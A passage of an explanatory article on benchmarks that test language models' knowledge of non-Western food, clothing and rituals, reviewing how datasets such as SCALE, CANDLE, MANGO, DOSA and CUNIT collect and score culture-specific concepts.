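# Culture-specific concept benchmarks: testing what language models know about non-Western food, clothing and rituals

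## What a culture-specific concept is and what a benchmark asks about it

A culture-specific concept is an object, practice or idea that belongs to a particular culture and has no exact counterpart in most others. Examples include the honggaitou, a red cloth that hides a Chinese bride's face, and the kola-nut rite of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers, to measure what language models know about such concepts. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from huge quantities of text and then produces text. Researchers worry that these models learn mostly from Western material, even though people everywhere use them. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 300 papers on the problem and on attempts to fix it. Most benchmark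 papers in the area date from after 2016.

### Name, appearance, use and meaning

A honggaitou is a plain square of red fabric that a Han Chinese bride traditionally puts over her head before the groom comes to fetch her. She wears it through the ceremonies until he lifts it off with a stick. A cheongsam is a Chinese dress that women wear on special occasions, including weddings. *How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) matches the white veil of a Western bride with the honggaitou because of how people use them. Brides wear the honggaitou and the veil at their weddings, and both carry a wish for good fortune. Colour doesn't help to match them, since the honggaitou is red for luck and joy, while white is the colour of death in Chinese tradition and weddings used to avoid it. Someone who has only seen photographs might not separate the honggaitou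 from the cheongsam, because a bride can wear both at once.

Knowledge of the honggaitou has at least four parts: what people call it, what it looks like, who uses it and when, and what it means to them. A model can easily have some of these without the others. If its training data included the phrase "honggaitou, a Chinese bridal veil" only a few times, it may supply the name but be unable to explain the stick or the lucky colour. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, might accurately describe a red cloth over a woman's head but fail to recognise that the image shows a wedding.

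Test builders have mostly asked models to name things. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) took a picture of a rice cake from the Philippines out of CVQA, a well-known set of questions about pictures, and compared the existing questions with those a student of material culture would ask. The dataset had one question on the cake's name and one on when Filipinos usually sell it. It had none on the cake's colour, whether people eat it together with the other things on the plate, its religious significance, who makes or eats it, or whether it comes from a home kitchen or a street stall. One picture is weak evidence about a whole dataset, but Yadav and colleagues also reviewed 35 recent papers on images and culture and found that datasets in this field often stop at naming or recognising a thing within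 a broad category such as food or clothing.

### Defining the concept

The idea of a culture-specific concept comes from translation studies, where it is usually called a "culture-specific item" and sometimes realia, a cultureme or a cultural reference. These items matter to translators because the other language has no ready word for them. In *The translation of food-related culture-specific items in the COVALT corpus*, Marco counts a food as culture-specific only if the target culture lacks it or has something significantly different. The label is therefore relative. A dish that is culture-specific for a reader in Denmark may be an ordinary lunch for a reader in a country neighbouring the dish's home, so any list of "culture-specific" objects is drawn up with some outsider in mind, even if its compilers don't specify which. The outsider need not be Western. In *XCR-Bench*, Kabir, Ahmed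 and colleagues (2026) began with American and British items such as Halloween, Fahrenheit and the wedding ring, and had annotators look for counterparts in Chinese, Arab and Bengali culture.

Benchmark builders most often collect cultural artifacts, which are culture-specific concepts that one can name and list, such as dishes, garments and festivals.

Peter Newmark's 1988 translation textbook divides culture-specific concepts into five categories, and this is the most common way of sorting them. The examples here come from Kabir and colleagues.

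| Category | What it takes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | Plants, animals, landscape, climate | Khamsin, a seasonal desert wind in Egypt |
| Material culture | Tools, clothing, buildings, food | Shamagh, the checked men's headdress of the Gulf; iftar, the meal that breaks the Ramadan fast |
| Social culture | Work, leisure, communal gatherings | Majlis, an Arab council or sitting room for community discussion |
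| Organisations, customs and ideas | Political, legal, religious and artistic systems | Barangay, the smallest administrative division in the Philippines |
| Gestures and habits | Body language and routine behaviour | Moutza, an offensive hand gesture in Greece |

The categories overlap. Iftar is classed as material culture because it is food, but a model that knew only what is served would not understand the meal's significance. Marco observes that food belongs to most, if not all, of the categories: ingredients come from nature, meals are social occasions, political and religious organisations use them, and table manners and blessings are habits.

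Kabir and colleagues deal with this problem by classifying the sentence instead of the object. Their example is jeans. In "He wore a pair of jeans with a white T-shirt", jeans are material culture. In a second sentence, someone feels fine wearing jeans to the office on a Friday because the company has a casual dress norm. Here jeans count as social culture because the sentence depends on a workplace rule. Knowing what jeans are is enough to understand the first sentence but not the second. I think this is the right approach, though it leaves room for judgement. Two annotators who sorted the sentences reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent agreement, but careful readers still regularly put the same sentence in different categories.

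Newmark's categories don't distinguish concepts by depth, so Kabir and colleagues also use three levels based on the work of the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. The visible level covers things an onlooker could point to, such as a fish and chips supper or a brass band. The semi-visible level covers rituals, customs and rules of propriety, such as saying grace before dinner. The invisible level covers attitudes to things like time, power and self-reliance, as when someone arrives ten minutes early for a meeting because punctuality matters. Jeans appear again at the semi-visible level, in a sentence about a man who wears a suit to a job interview and jeans to a barbecue.

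These labels have moved some way from their original meaning. In *The Silent Language*, Hall (1959) used formal, informal and technical to describe ways of behaving and learning. In one Colorado mountain town, everybody skied in winter and nobody questioned it, so skiing there was a formal tradition. Weekend skiers from Denver learned informally, by imitation, and could explain skiing only by saying "Watch me." Skiing became technical when analysts filmed experts in the Alps and broke their movements into teachable parts. Hall held that all three modes are present in any situation, with one dominant. He does mention the iceberg, the image now attached to his name, but as a teaching aid for an older theory with only two levels, overt and covert, which he says soon proved inadequate. Kabir and colleagues, who cite a later book of Hall's from 1976, equate technical with visible, formal with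 semi-visible and informal with invisible. A plate of fish and chips is visible, but it is hard to see how it is technical in Hall's original sense. The three levels work well enough as a rough scale of how much an outsider can see, but they should not be used for more than that.

Heritage policy makes a simpler distinction between tangible culture, which people can see or touch, such as food and clothing, and intangible culture, which consists of practices and beliefs. But even the official definition of intangible culture in the 2003 international convention, reprinted in the UK Government's *Convention Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2024), covers practices, knowledge and skills together with the "instruments, objects, artefacts and cultural spaces" that go with them. Questions about a kola nut, which is tangible, and the rite around it, which is intangible, soon overlap.

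### The parts of a benchmark

The veil comparison illustrates the basic terms. An item is one question plus whatever the model sees with it. In this item, the model has to say which of two Chinese garments, the honggaitou or the cheongsam, is closer to the Western bridal veil in its users, occasions and significance. The reference answer is the one the builders count as right, here the honggaitou. The format is multiple choice because the model picks from options, and the cheongsam is the distractor, or wrong option. How much the model needs to know depends heavily on the distractor. If the builders had paired the honggaitou with a rice cooker, a model could have answered correctly knowing only which of the two is something to wear.

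A model that guesses between two options will be right about half the time. This chance level falls to 25% with four options, so a score of 60% is weak on a two-option test but respectable on a four-option one. Kabir and colleagues point to evidence that models can give entirely different answers to a multiple-choice question when only the order of the options changes. A careful benchmark builder therefore asks each question in more than one order.

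The alternative to multiple choice is an open-ended answer, which the model writes in its own words. A number of researchers now want to move to this format, and *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) has the subtitle *Beyond Multiple Choice*. Open-ended answers are much harder to guess, but someone has to mark them and decide, for example, whether "a red wedding scarf" correctly describes the honggaitou. Software that counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer handles such cases badly, and Yadav and colleagues note that its scores often disagree with human judgement. Human markers from the culture do better but are slow and expensive. Many benchmark builders therefore use a second language model, called the model judge, to mark the answers. The risk is that the judge knows no more about the object than the model it is marking.

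A model's score also needs to be compared with a human baseline, the score people get on the same items, which is often lower than one might expect. On the clothing items in Li and colleagues' test, people scored 100% when the two options differed most in how close they were to the query and 79% when they differed least, so a model that scored 79% on the harder group would have matched the human baseline.

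Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) criticizes most cultural benchmarks for reporting a single overall accuracy, which mixes difficulty with the culture and ordinary errors of general knowledge. A model may fail a question about a Korean wedding because it knows little about Korea or because it failed to follow a long question, and both failures lower the overall accuracy by the same amount.

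### Why general tests leave these objects out

People who build general knowledge tests have little reason to ask about the honggaitou. They usually work from school subjects, professional exams and everyday facts that they expect any educated person to know, and they tend to imagine that person as someone like themselves. If a few questions about such concepts get in, they barely affect the average score.

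Translating the test doesn't help much, because it changes the language of the questions but not their subjects. A question about Thanksgiving is still about Thanksgiving in Igbo, and the translated test still contains nothing about kola nuts. The same problem arises with training data. Pawar and colleagues describe CIDAR, an Arabic collection of instructions and answers whose makers translated an existing dataset with ChatGPT and then had to adapt the cultural content by hand, with native speakers checking the language. Borrowing categories is a milder form of the problem. Yadav and colleagues trace CVQA's list of topics, slightly modified, to an earlier dataset of general questions about pictures, which had no cultural purpose.

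"Non-Western" is the usual name for what is missing, but it is a crude one. For Kabir and colleagues, "Western" means the United States and Britain, with a few examples from the rest of Europe. Li and colleagues cover ten countries, including five in Asia and one in Africa (Nigeria), but left out South America because Wikipedia had too little on its concepts. A result about "non-Western culture" may therefore be mostly a result about Asia. The label also hides gaps in the coverage of Western cultures. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), for example, was created to meet a perceived need for a benchmark of Danish culture, and is based on Denmark's official definition of its heritage. Replacing the label with a list of countries doesn't solve the problem, because cultures vary within countries and extend across borders.

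### Knowledge of objects and surveys of values

Much of the research labelled "culture" measures opinions rather than knowledge of culture-specific concepts. Researchers give a model multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, such as the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center's global polls, and compare its answers with those of people in a given country. Pawar and colleagues note that some authors call a match between a model's views and a group's "cultural alignment". Their own term, "cultural awareness", covers alignment as well as knowledge of norms, artifacts and what artifacts mean. Such a broad term is reasonable for a survey of the whole field, but it puts quite different scores under one name.

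A question about a culture-specific concept, such as when a bride puts on the honggaitou, has an answer that plenty of people in China could confirm or correct. A survey question about values, such as how important religion is in your life, has no correct answer, only a range of answers that varies from country to country. A model could describe a Chinese wedding without a mistake and still answer the survey as a typical Californian would. It could also give the average Chinese answer to every survey question without knowing what a honggaitou is. Kabir and colleagues make a related point about the West, that a model's bias towards a culture does not show that the model is competent in it.

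Etiquette is near the border between facts about a culture and opinions. A benchmark can test whether an office accepts jeans on a Friday, because that is a fact about the people who work there, but whether offices should have dress codes is a question for surveys.

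## How the lists of objects are collected

Benchmark builders get their lists of objects from four main places: encyclopedias and databases, ordinary web pages, language models, and people who belong to the culture. The choice affects every later score because a benchmark only tests objects on its list. If the list leaves out the honggaitou, for example, no question will test whether a model knows what it is. Some of the collections described here come with their own test, while others are raw material that researchers can turn into questions.

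### Encyclopedias and knowledge bases

Li and colleagues took the concepts for their test from Wikipedia. Its sister project Wikidata is easier for a program to search because it stores facts as entries joined by labelled links. For instance, the entry for a garment can have an "instance of" link to the entry "traditional costume".

In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata as the first source for SCALE, a collection of cultural artifacts from 29 countries that Google Research first released in 2025. Their program searched an August 2024 copy of Wikidata for items linked in certain ways to certain kinds of entry, and kept those that belonged to one of the 29 countries. For cuisine, it looked for anything that was an instance or part of "dish", "native cuisine" or a couple of similar entries. Each result is a name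 with a country and a category, such as lavash, Armenia, cuisine, whereas BLEnD, a well-known test of everyday knowledge, consists of ready-made questions and answers.

Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of SCALE's data, so a random sample of its items would test little else. Stepanyan and colleagues attribute this to how much people have written about castles and wars, while food and clothing differ from region to region, change quickly and are less well documented. Their search settings probably made the imbalance worse, because they included nearly forty entry types for landmarks, such as skyscrapers, lighthouses and nightclubs, but only five for clothing. The other categories are holidays and festivals, sportspeople and sports teams. Nigeria is one of the 29 countries covered, and the kola nut could be listed under cuisine, but the rite around it has no obvious place.

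Searching Wikidata takes little effort, but it covers many non-Western countries poorly. Its entries are most complete in English, whichever country they concern, so the SCALE team collected the names in English and then had them translated into local languages. Human translators handled food and clothing, where a careless translation could turn "kimono" into "dress". The team used only one language per country, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria.

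Encyclopedias also tend to explain things to outsiders. *DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) criticises Wikipedia for likening the dosa, a crisp savoury dish from southern India, to a crepe. People who grew up eating dosas wouldn't describe them that way. A question writer who relies on the encyclopedia therefore copies an outsider's description along with the name.

### Web text

Web pages mention many customs that have no encyclopedia entry, but they are hard to find among billions of sentences about other things. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes CANDLE, a system built to find them. It collects statements, such as "The bride usually wears red in a traditional Chinese wedding," instead of names.

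CANDLE starts from C4, a cleaned-up copy of 365 million English web pages, and a list of 386 groups (272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations). For places and religions, it looks for statements about food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. It works in six steps, and the figures for food in 196 countries show how much it discards.

First, the program finds every sentence that mentions a country by its usual name, another name or the name for its people ("Colombians"). This cuts 8 billion sentences to 300 million. Next, it uses handwritten rules about grammar and wording, most of them from an earlier project, to keep general statements such as "Germans like their currywurst" and remove accounts of one person's experience such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". This leaves 13 million sentences.

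The third step sorts sentences by topic. Nguyen and colleagues used an existing model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, so they didn't have to hand-label the thousands of examples normally needed to train a classifier. For each web sentence, the model estimates the probability that "This text is about food" follows from it. The sentence passes if that probability is at least 0.5 and no off-topic label, such as politics or business, gets more than 0.3. A sentence about German beer festivals can count under both drinks and traditions. For food, 769,000 sentences remain.

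Many of these sentences make the same claim, such as "Fried rice is a popular Chinese dish" and "Fried rice is a famous dish from China", so the fourth step groups them. The program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. It then keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, writes one sentence to represent each group, or cluster. In the fifth step, the program labels each cluster with its main concepts, the phrases of up to three words that occur in more than 60% of its sentences.

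Finally, CANDLE ranks the clusters by how interesting they are. The score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- frequency, the size of the cluster compared with others for the same country and topic
- distinctiveness, how rarely people make the same claim about other countries
- specificity, the share of nouns in the summary sentence
- relevance, the average topic probability from the third step

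The program calculates distinctiveness by dividing the number of sentences in all the food clusters by the number in clusters that make much the same claim about any country. If half of all food sentences said that some country's food is good, the ratio for that claim would be 2, while a claim found in one sentence out of 10,000 would have a ratio of 10,000. The program then takes the logarithms of these ratios and rescales them from 0 to 1. It also removes likely restaurant advertisements (anything containing "the menu") and breeds such as the German Shepherd. About 8,800 food clusters remain for the 196 countries.

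Over all its groups and topics, CANDLE produced 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters. The figures for places are very uneven.

| Topic | Sentences | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 240,459 | 12,981 |
| Traditions | 214,931 | 13,606 |
| Rituals | 116,839 | 8,007 |
| Drinks | 95,394 | 5,923 |
| Clothing | 14,170 | 1,237 |

There is one sentence about clothing for every seventeen about food. The clothing clusters average fewer than five for each of the 272 places, which is little material for a test about garments.

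CANDLE misses whatever English-speaking web authors don't write about. It also misses much of what they rarely mention, which researchers call the long tail, because it summarises only clusters of three or more sentences and discards clusters that come from too few websites. These rules sensibly protect against one blogger's mistake, but they also exclude any custom described in only two English sentences, however accurate those are. CANDLE also loses information by keeping only single sentences, which can record that a bride wears red but can hardly describe the whole order of a ceremony.

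The remaining statements are of fair quality. Paid online workers rated the plausibility of statements from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.50 for five large countries (the United States, China, India, Germany and France) but 1.25 for a sample from all 196 countries. The samples came from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Most of the workers were American or Indian, and the instructions encouraged them to search the web when they didn't recognise a claim. Their rating of a Ghanaian custom may therefore show little more than whether a claim from one web page matches another page.

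### Language models as a source

Language models are trained on much of the web, so researchers can ask one for a list. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for twenty short sentences at a time on topics such as clothing habits in China. The answers were as plausible as CANDLE's but much blander, for example that in winter "people in China wear coats and scarves to keep warm". The researchers then had GPT-3 guess a country from five statements with its name blanked out. It was right 75% of the time with CANDLE's statements and 58% with its own.

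The approach improved with newer models. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, built the MANGO collection entirely from GPT-3.5 output. They either gave the model a concept, such as chopsticks, and asked for contrasting statements about different cultures, or gave it a culture, such as Japan, and let it pick the concepts. Asking for contrasts discourages statements that are true everywhere. They then used new concepts and cultures from the first round as prompts for a second. After filtering and clustering, they had 167,000 statements on 30,000 concepts and 11,000 cultures. The run took less than five hours in January 2024 and cost $112. Online workers rated the statements 1.53 out of 2 for cultural relevance, compared with 1.42 for CANDLE's.

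A reader who doubts a statement in CANDLE can look up the page it came from. MANGO's statements can't be traced this way, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5 was trained on, so MANGO's gaps are hard to predict. Its counts give some idea of them, with 9,097 statements about the United States, 4,597 about Japan and 73 about Maori culture. Even the larger sets contain a lot of repetition. In *LLMから抽出した日本文化知識のデータベース構築と活用*, Ohashi and Iyatomi (大橋 and 彌冨) used a model trained on Japanese text to generate another 4,597 items about Japan. A standard measure of overlap between items was 0.350 for their set, compared with 0.787 for MANGO's. The choice of model, and probably the language it was trained on, can matter a good deal even for a country as well documented as Japan.

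*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts cultural knowledge from language models by prompting them repeatedly. This method is somewhat circular for building a benchmark. If the kola-nut rite is missing from a model's training data, the model won't list it, and a test made from that list won't reveal the gap.

The SCALE team prompted a model repeatedly to get items beyond its first answers. For each pair of country and category, such as Mexico and festivals, they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the items already found in Wikidata and asked for 30 others. They then added those 30 to the list of excluded answers and asked again, ten times in all, for up to 300 new items per pair. Repeated prompting reaches less common artifacts, but the risk of invented ones grows with each round, because the model must produce 30 names even if it has run out of real ones.

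People therefore had to check the results, but the team could check only some of them. They ranked the items in each list by popularity in web searches and sent the bottom 30% to three annotators from the country. For a full list of 300, the annotators checked 90 items and the team accepted the other 210 unchecked. The annotators judged whether each item was part of their country's culture and fitted the category. For example, they should accept pizza as a food in Italy and reject the Eiffel Tower as a landmark in Italy. The team kept any item that at least one annotator accepted.

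Stepanyan and colleagues chose this lenient rule because cultures vary within a country. Two annotators from the capital may not know a dish from one valley, and a majority vote would then delete it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a country's annotators would recognise a genuine regional dish and that they answer independently. One yes in three keeps the dish 78% of the time, whereas a majority vote keeps it 35% of the time. The lenient rule also keeps more false entries. If each annotator has a 10% chance of saying yes to something the model invented, perhaps because the name sounds right, the lenient rule keeps it 27% of the time and a majority vote 3%.

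The lenient rule is reasonable for a list of candidates that someone will review again, but it is much riskier if a test builder treats every entry as a correct answer. Recording the number of yes votes for each item would take little effort and would let users set their own threshold.

The unchecked 70% is arguably the bigger worry. The team assumed that invented or mistaken items would attract few searches. That is plausible for pure inventions, but a model can also assign a famous item to the wrong place, and that item would still attract many searches. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the popular items may contain undetected errors.

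### Members of the community

The remaining source is people who live with the objects. For SCALE, contributors in nine countries (Brazil, Germany, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) suggested dishes, garments and festivals. The team picked these three categories because databases cover them worst. The contributors supplied roughly 200 items per category that neither Wikidata nor Gemini had produced, which shows that ten rounds of prompting had not found everything even in fairly ordinary parts of life such as food and clothes.

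DOSA relies on people at every stage of collection. Seth and colleagues wanted artifacts that Indians from a given state regard as their own, described in the words they would use among themselves. They first ran a survey asking people to name the state that best represented their cultural identity and list five artifacts that others from that state would know. After cleaning, the survey gave 267 artifacts from 18 states. This is one fewer than the 19 regional cultures mentioned in the paper because the researchers couldn't gather data from Madhya Pradesh.

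To get descriptions, the researchers recruited new participants, six from each state, for a game based on Taboo. Two people from the same state took turns. One described an artifact in up to five simple sentences without using a synonym for it, and the other had two guesses and couldn't ask questions. The researchers told the person giving clues to stick to what most people from the state would know and what set the artifact apart. Participants from Assam described the jappi as bamboo headgear that farmers, fishermen and tea-garden workers wear, now also sold as a gift with velvet decoration. Three people described each artifact, mostly in similar terms.

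The game also helped people remember more artifacts. Afterwards the researchers asked each pair what was missing from the list, and the answers added 348 artifacts, for a total of 615 from 260 participants. One player said that such things are normally "very implicit to us". Players accepted the survey's artifacts as important but said that many were popular all over India, whereas the later ones were more local. The list grew from 11 to 67 artifacts in Assam but did not grow in Delhi.

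Seth and colleagues then had four language models play the guesser: GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and small versions of the openly available Llama 2 and Falcon. All four date from 2023 and have long since been replaced. Each model received the clues and the name of the state, and had two guesses. GPT-4 did best overall, although PaLM 2 beat it on the survey artifacts in Bihar, Haryana and Rajasthan. Falcon guessed almost nothing correctly. GPT-4's scores varied widely between states (the number of artifacts is in brackets).

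| State | GPT-4, survey artifacts | GPT-4, artifacts added after the game |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 75% (16) | 70% (13) |
| Maharashtra | 69% (16) | 62% (18) |
| Punjab | 65% (20) | 48% (25) |
| Haryana | 58% (12) | 0% (17) |
| West Bengal | 55% (20) | 56% (18) |
| Assam | 45% (11) | 9% (56) |
| Chhattisgarh | 22% (9) | 0% (10) |

Across all the states combined, the model scored about 57% on the survey artifacts and 28% on the later ones. The people and states were largely similar in both cases, so changing the collection method halved the model's score. With only the survey artifacts, the model would have appeared to have a decent grasp of Indian culture.

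The differences between individual states call for more caution, since Chhattisgarh has only nine artifacts and a single guess moves its score by 11 percentage points. Seth and colleagues point out that Assam and Chhattisgarh are among the poorer states, which might mean less text online. Yet GPT-4 got 71% on the survey artifacts from Jharkhand, which is also very poor. Seth and colleagues give no success rate for the human guessers, so it is hard to tell which clues were too vague.

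The models confused Karwa Chauth and Teej, both festivals at which women fast for their husbands' long lives. Karwa Chauth is Punjabi and familiar from Bollywood films, while Teej belongs mainly to Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. The models tended to choose Karwa Chauth, the better-known festival, even when the prompt named the state. SCALE's check would tend to miss this sort of error because the wrong answer is popular. Other failures had less to do with culture. The models sometimes lost track of what the clues referred to, and it helped to add a few words saying that the thing was a flower.

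A list collected from a community depends on which members are asked. DOSA's survey was in English and open only to people with at least twelve years of schooling. The company that ran it does reach poorer and rural Indians, and the researchers recruited players for the game at public universities and among charity volunteers to widen the mix. Still, someone who knew a village rite only in the local language had little chance of contributing. Within large states such as Karnataka and Uttar Pradesh, the names of artifacts varied, and sometimes their uses did too.

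### Scale against local knowledge

Local knowledge is expensive to collect. MANGO's statements cost less than a tenth of a cent each. For DOSA, Seth and colleagues paid participants 500 rupees each, or roughly 200 rupees (about $2.50) per artifact. That excludes the time researchers spent refereeing games that lasted an hour or more. SCALE is a compromise that collects objects automatically for all 29 countries and uses contributors in nine. This works least well for countries with poor Wikidata coverage and no contributors. Of the five African countries in SCALE, only Ghana had contributors.

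The large automatic collections contain less about small groups than their totals suggest. MANGO covers 11,000 cultures but has only 73 statements about Maori culture, about as many as the 67 artifacts DOSA collected for Assam through a short survey and a game played by three pairs of people. Automatic methods work well for covering many countries quickly. For a particular community, and especially for its clothing and rituals, a few afternoons with people who know it well may yield as much.

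### Scoring how specific a statement is

Large collections also contain many statements that are true of a country but just as true elsewhere, like the one about winter coats. *Conceptual Cultural Index* proposes a score for separating the two. A language model reads a sentence and estimates, from 0 to 1, how common the thing described is in each country of a chosen set. The program does this three times and averages the results. The index for a target country is its own estimate minus the average for the others:

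CCI(x; t, C) = p(t) − (sum of p(c) for every other country c in C) / (n − 1)

Here x is the sentence, t is the target country, C is the set of n countries, and p is the averaged estimate. A score near 1 means the practice is specific to the target country, a score near 0 means it is about equally common everywhere, and a score near −1 means it is found in the other countries instead.

The code published with *Conceptual Cultural Index* works through the example of throwing beans during Setsubun, a Japanese seasonal festival. Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, gave the custom scores of 0.95 for Japan, 0.20 for China, 0.10 for South Korea and 0.05 for the United States. The index is Japan's score minus the average of the other three, which is about 0.12, giving 0.83. Taking milk out of the refrigerator had an index of 0.04 when the United States was the target and was compared with 18 other countries.

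The score depends by design on which countries are compared. In the Japanese version of *Conceptual Cultural Index*, a sentence about brush calligraphy scores high for Japan when the other countries are Brazil, France and the United States, but low when China and South Korea replace Brazil and France. Anyone who uses the index therefore has to specify the comparison countries.

To validate the index, the researchers had GPT-5 write short sentences about Japanese customs and about everyday events that could happen anywhere, removed duplicates and obvious mistakes by hand, and kept 200 of each. They then measured how often a randomly chosen Japanese sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen general one, where guessing would give 50%. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, the figure was 96%. *Conceptual Cultural Index* also reports a simpler method, in which the model gives a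 specificity score directly, and gpt-oss-20b did just as well that way. The subtraction clearly helped three of the four other models, raising one Japanese-trained model from 77% to 91% and another from 84% to 95%.

The index can also show how culture-specific an existing test is. Of 1,119 questions in a Japanese commonsense test, 583 scored 0.1 or less, so more than half had little to do with Japan in particular. Llama 3.1 answered 90% of those correctly, but 82% of the 173 questions that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. For a model trained on Japanese data, accuracy fell from 97% to 94%.

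A language model wrote the validation sentences and other language models scored them, so the 96% partly measures how much models agree with each other about Japan, a country they know well. The prompt also tells the model to answer 0.50 when unsure, which is a problem for obscure objects. If a model had never heard of the jappi, the headgear of Assamese tea workers, following this instruction would mean giving 0.50 for India and for everywhere else. The index would then be 0, which would wrongly mark the jappi as universal.

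## Matching objects across cultures by use and meaning

One way to test what a model knows about the meaning of dishes and garments is to name an object from one culture and ask which of two objects from another culture plays a more similar part in people's lives. Li and colleagues built the CUNIT benchmark from such questions. Their main example compares the bridal veil with the honggaitou and the cheongsam. CUNIT covers only clothing and food, and its 2024 results are for models from 2023.

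### Matching by category

The closest earlier work matched objects by type. English has no word of its own for the erhu, a Chinese instrument with two strings and a bow, so someone explaining it might call it a Chinese violin. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Cultural Concept Adaptation on Multimodal Reasoning*, describe a program that finds such counterparts automatically.

The program uses WordNet and ConceptNet, public databases that link words by meaning. It starts from the Chinese word for the erhu and moves up to a broader Chinese term, "bowed string instrument". It then crosses to the English equivalent and moves down to narrower English words, including "violin" and "cello". If the program goes up one more level, to "musical instrument", before crossing, it also reaches the saxophone, the oboe and the drum. It treats a shorter route as a closer match, so it ranks the violin above the drum.

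Li and Zhang matched concepts across cultures to make training data rather than a test. For example, they replaced "violin" in English sentences with the Chinese word for the erhu, and replaced the violins in the pictures with erhus. They made such examples for Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Chinese concepts. After training on them, one vision-language model's average score on questions about pictures in those five languages rose from 53.5% to 57.3%. Guessing would score 50%. People agreed with about 84% of the program's maps linking concepts to their counterparts, and most of the errors came from broad terms that translated badly.

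Matching by category works well for the erhu because instruments of the same type tend to have similar uses, but it would work less well for the honggaitou. A program that searched for other kinds of headgear could choose the baseball cap as easily as the bridal veil. The honggaitou and the veil match because brides wear them, and a database of word types may not record that.

### Describing objects by their use

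For CUNIT, Li and colleagues recorded who uses each object, on what occasions, and what it signifies. They ignored shape, material and ingredients.

They had ChatGPT extract the sentences and phrases on these three points from each object's Wikipedia article. An annotator compared the excerpts with the full articles for 50 objects and found that ChatGPT had extracted about 94% of the relevant material. People then reduced the excerpts to key phrases and merged those with the same meaning, so that "Chinese brides" and "brides" both became "bride". They dropped any object whose phrases all concerned just one of the three points. Two annotators made separate lists, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, and the researchers merged these into 164 features. Each object has four or five on average.

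| | Users | Occasions | Significance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 35 | 31 | 32 | 98 |
| Food | 9 | 34 | 23 | 66 |

The users of clothing include brides, monks, postmen and swagmen (Australian travelling workers). Food has far fewer kinds of user, presumably because almost anyone can eat most dishes. The features that describe food's significance include hospitality, reunion and longevity.

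Many of the listed occasions for food are particular festivals, such as Passover, Thanksgiving and the Lantern Festival, which is a weakness in a test of what cultures have in common. Families in both the United States and Korea gather for a harvest holiday with its own dishes, but the list has "Thanksgiving" and no Korean equivalent. A Korean holiday dish would have to be labelled with a general feature such as "festival" or "feast", which doesn't match "Thanksgiving", so it would seem less similar to a Thanksgiving dish than it is.

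The high kappa means that two people reading the same excerpts found nearly the same features in them. They could still have repeated an article's mistakes and omissions. For example, if the article on a Nigerian dish omits the ceremony at which people serve it, the reference answers omit it too. The annotators who worked on the features came from China, India and the United States, so nobody from the other seven countries in CUNIT could correct such problems.

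ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 at the time, and Li and colleagues later tested the same version on the finished questions. This might have given the model a small advantage, though people chose the final features and its scores don't suggest that it gained much.

### Which objects survived

CUNIT has 285 objects from ten countries. Li and colleagues counted the entries in Wikipedia's clothing and cuisine categories for each country, then chose high-ranking countries from different continents, with extra ones from Asia. They kept only the objects with fairly detailed articles. The table compares the Wikipedia counts with the number of objects kept.

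| Country | Clothing in Wikipedia | Clothing in CUNIT | Food in Wikipedia | Food in CUNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 351 | 12 | 209 | 17 |
| China | 143 | 25 | 195 | 17 |
| Japan | 94 | 20 | 239 | 9 |
| Mexico | 19 | 5 | 255 | 4 |
| Italy | 43 | 24 | 216 | 31 |
| Korea | 72 | 24 | 133 | 3 |
| United States | 87 | 19 | 75 | 30 |
| Thailand | 25 | 5 | 115 | 2 |
| Australia | 46 | 7 | 89 | 14 |
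| Nigeria | 10 | 6 | 81 | 5 |

Italy has 55 objects and the United States 49, together more than a third of the benchmark. Li and colleagues list totals of 9 for Nigeria and 11 for Mexico, but their clothing and food counts add up to 11 for Nigeria and 9 for Mexico, so the totals appear to have been swapped. The country figures also add up to 279, six short of 285. Nigeria, the only African country, has less than 4% of the objects by either count.

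Much of the imbalance arose after the countries were selected. Wikipedia had 255 entries for Mexican food and 75 for American food, but CUNIT has 4 Mexican foods and 30 American ones. The number of Korean foods fell from 133 to 3. The test can't use articles that explain how to cook a dish but not who eats it, when or why. Wikipedia can therefore cover a cuisine quite well but contain little about what its dishes mean.

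A shortage of Wikipedia entries doesn't fully explain why South America is missing. Li and colleagues counted 99 clothing and food entries for Colombia, 88 for Peru and 85 for Brazil, close to Nigeria's 91. Clothing may have been the obstacle, since Wikipedia covered only one Brazilian garment and five Colombian ones. It had enough dishes to start with, although the Mexican figures suggest that few would have been kept.

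The country labels can also be misleading. The items labeled "Italy" include the calceus, a shoe that upper-class men wore in ancient Rome, and the pileus, a cap that Romans wore during the festival of Saturnalia. A model's score on these items reflects its knowledge of Roman history, not of how people in Italy dress today.

### From features to questions

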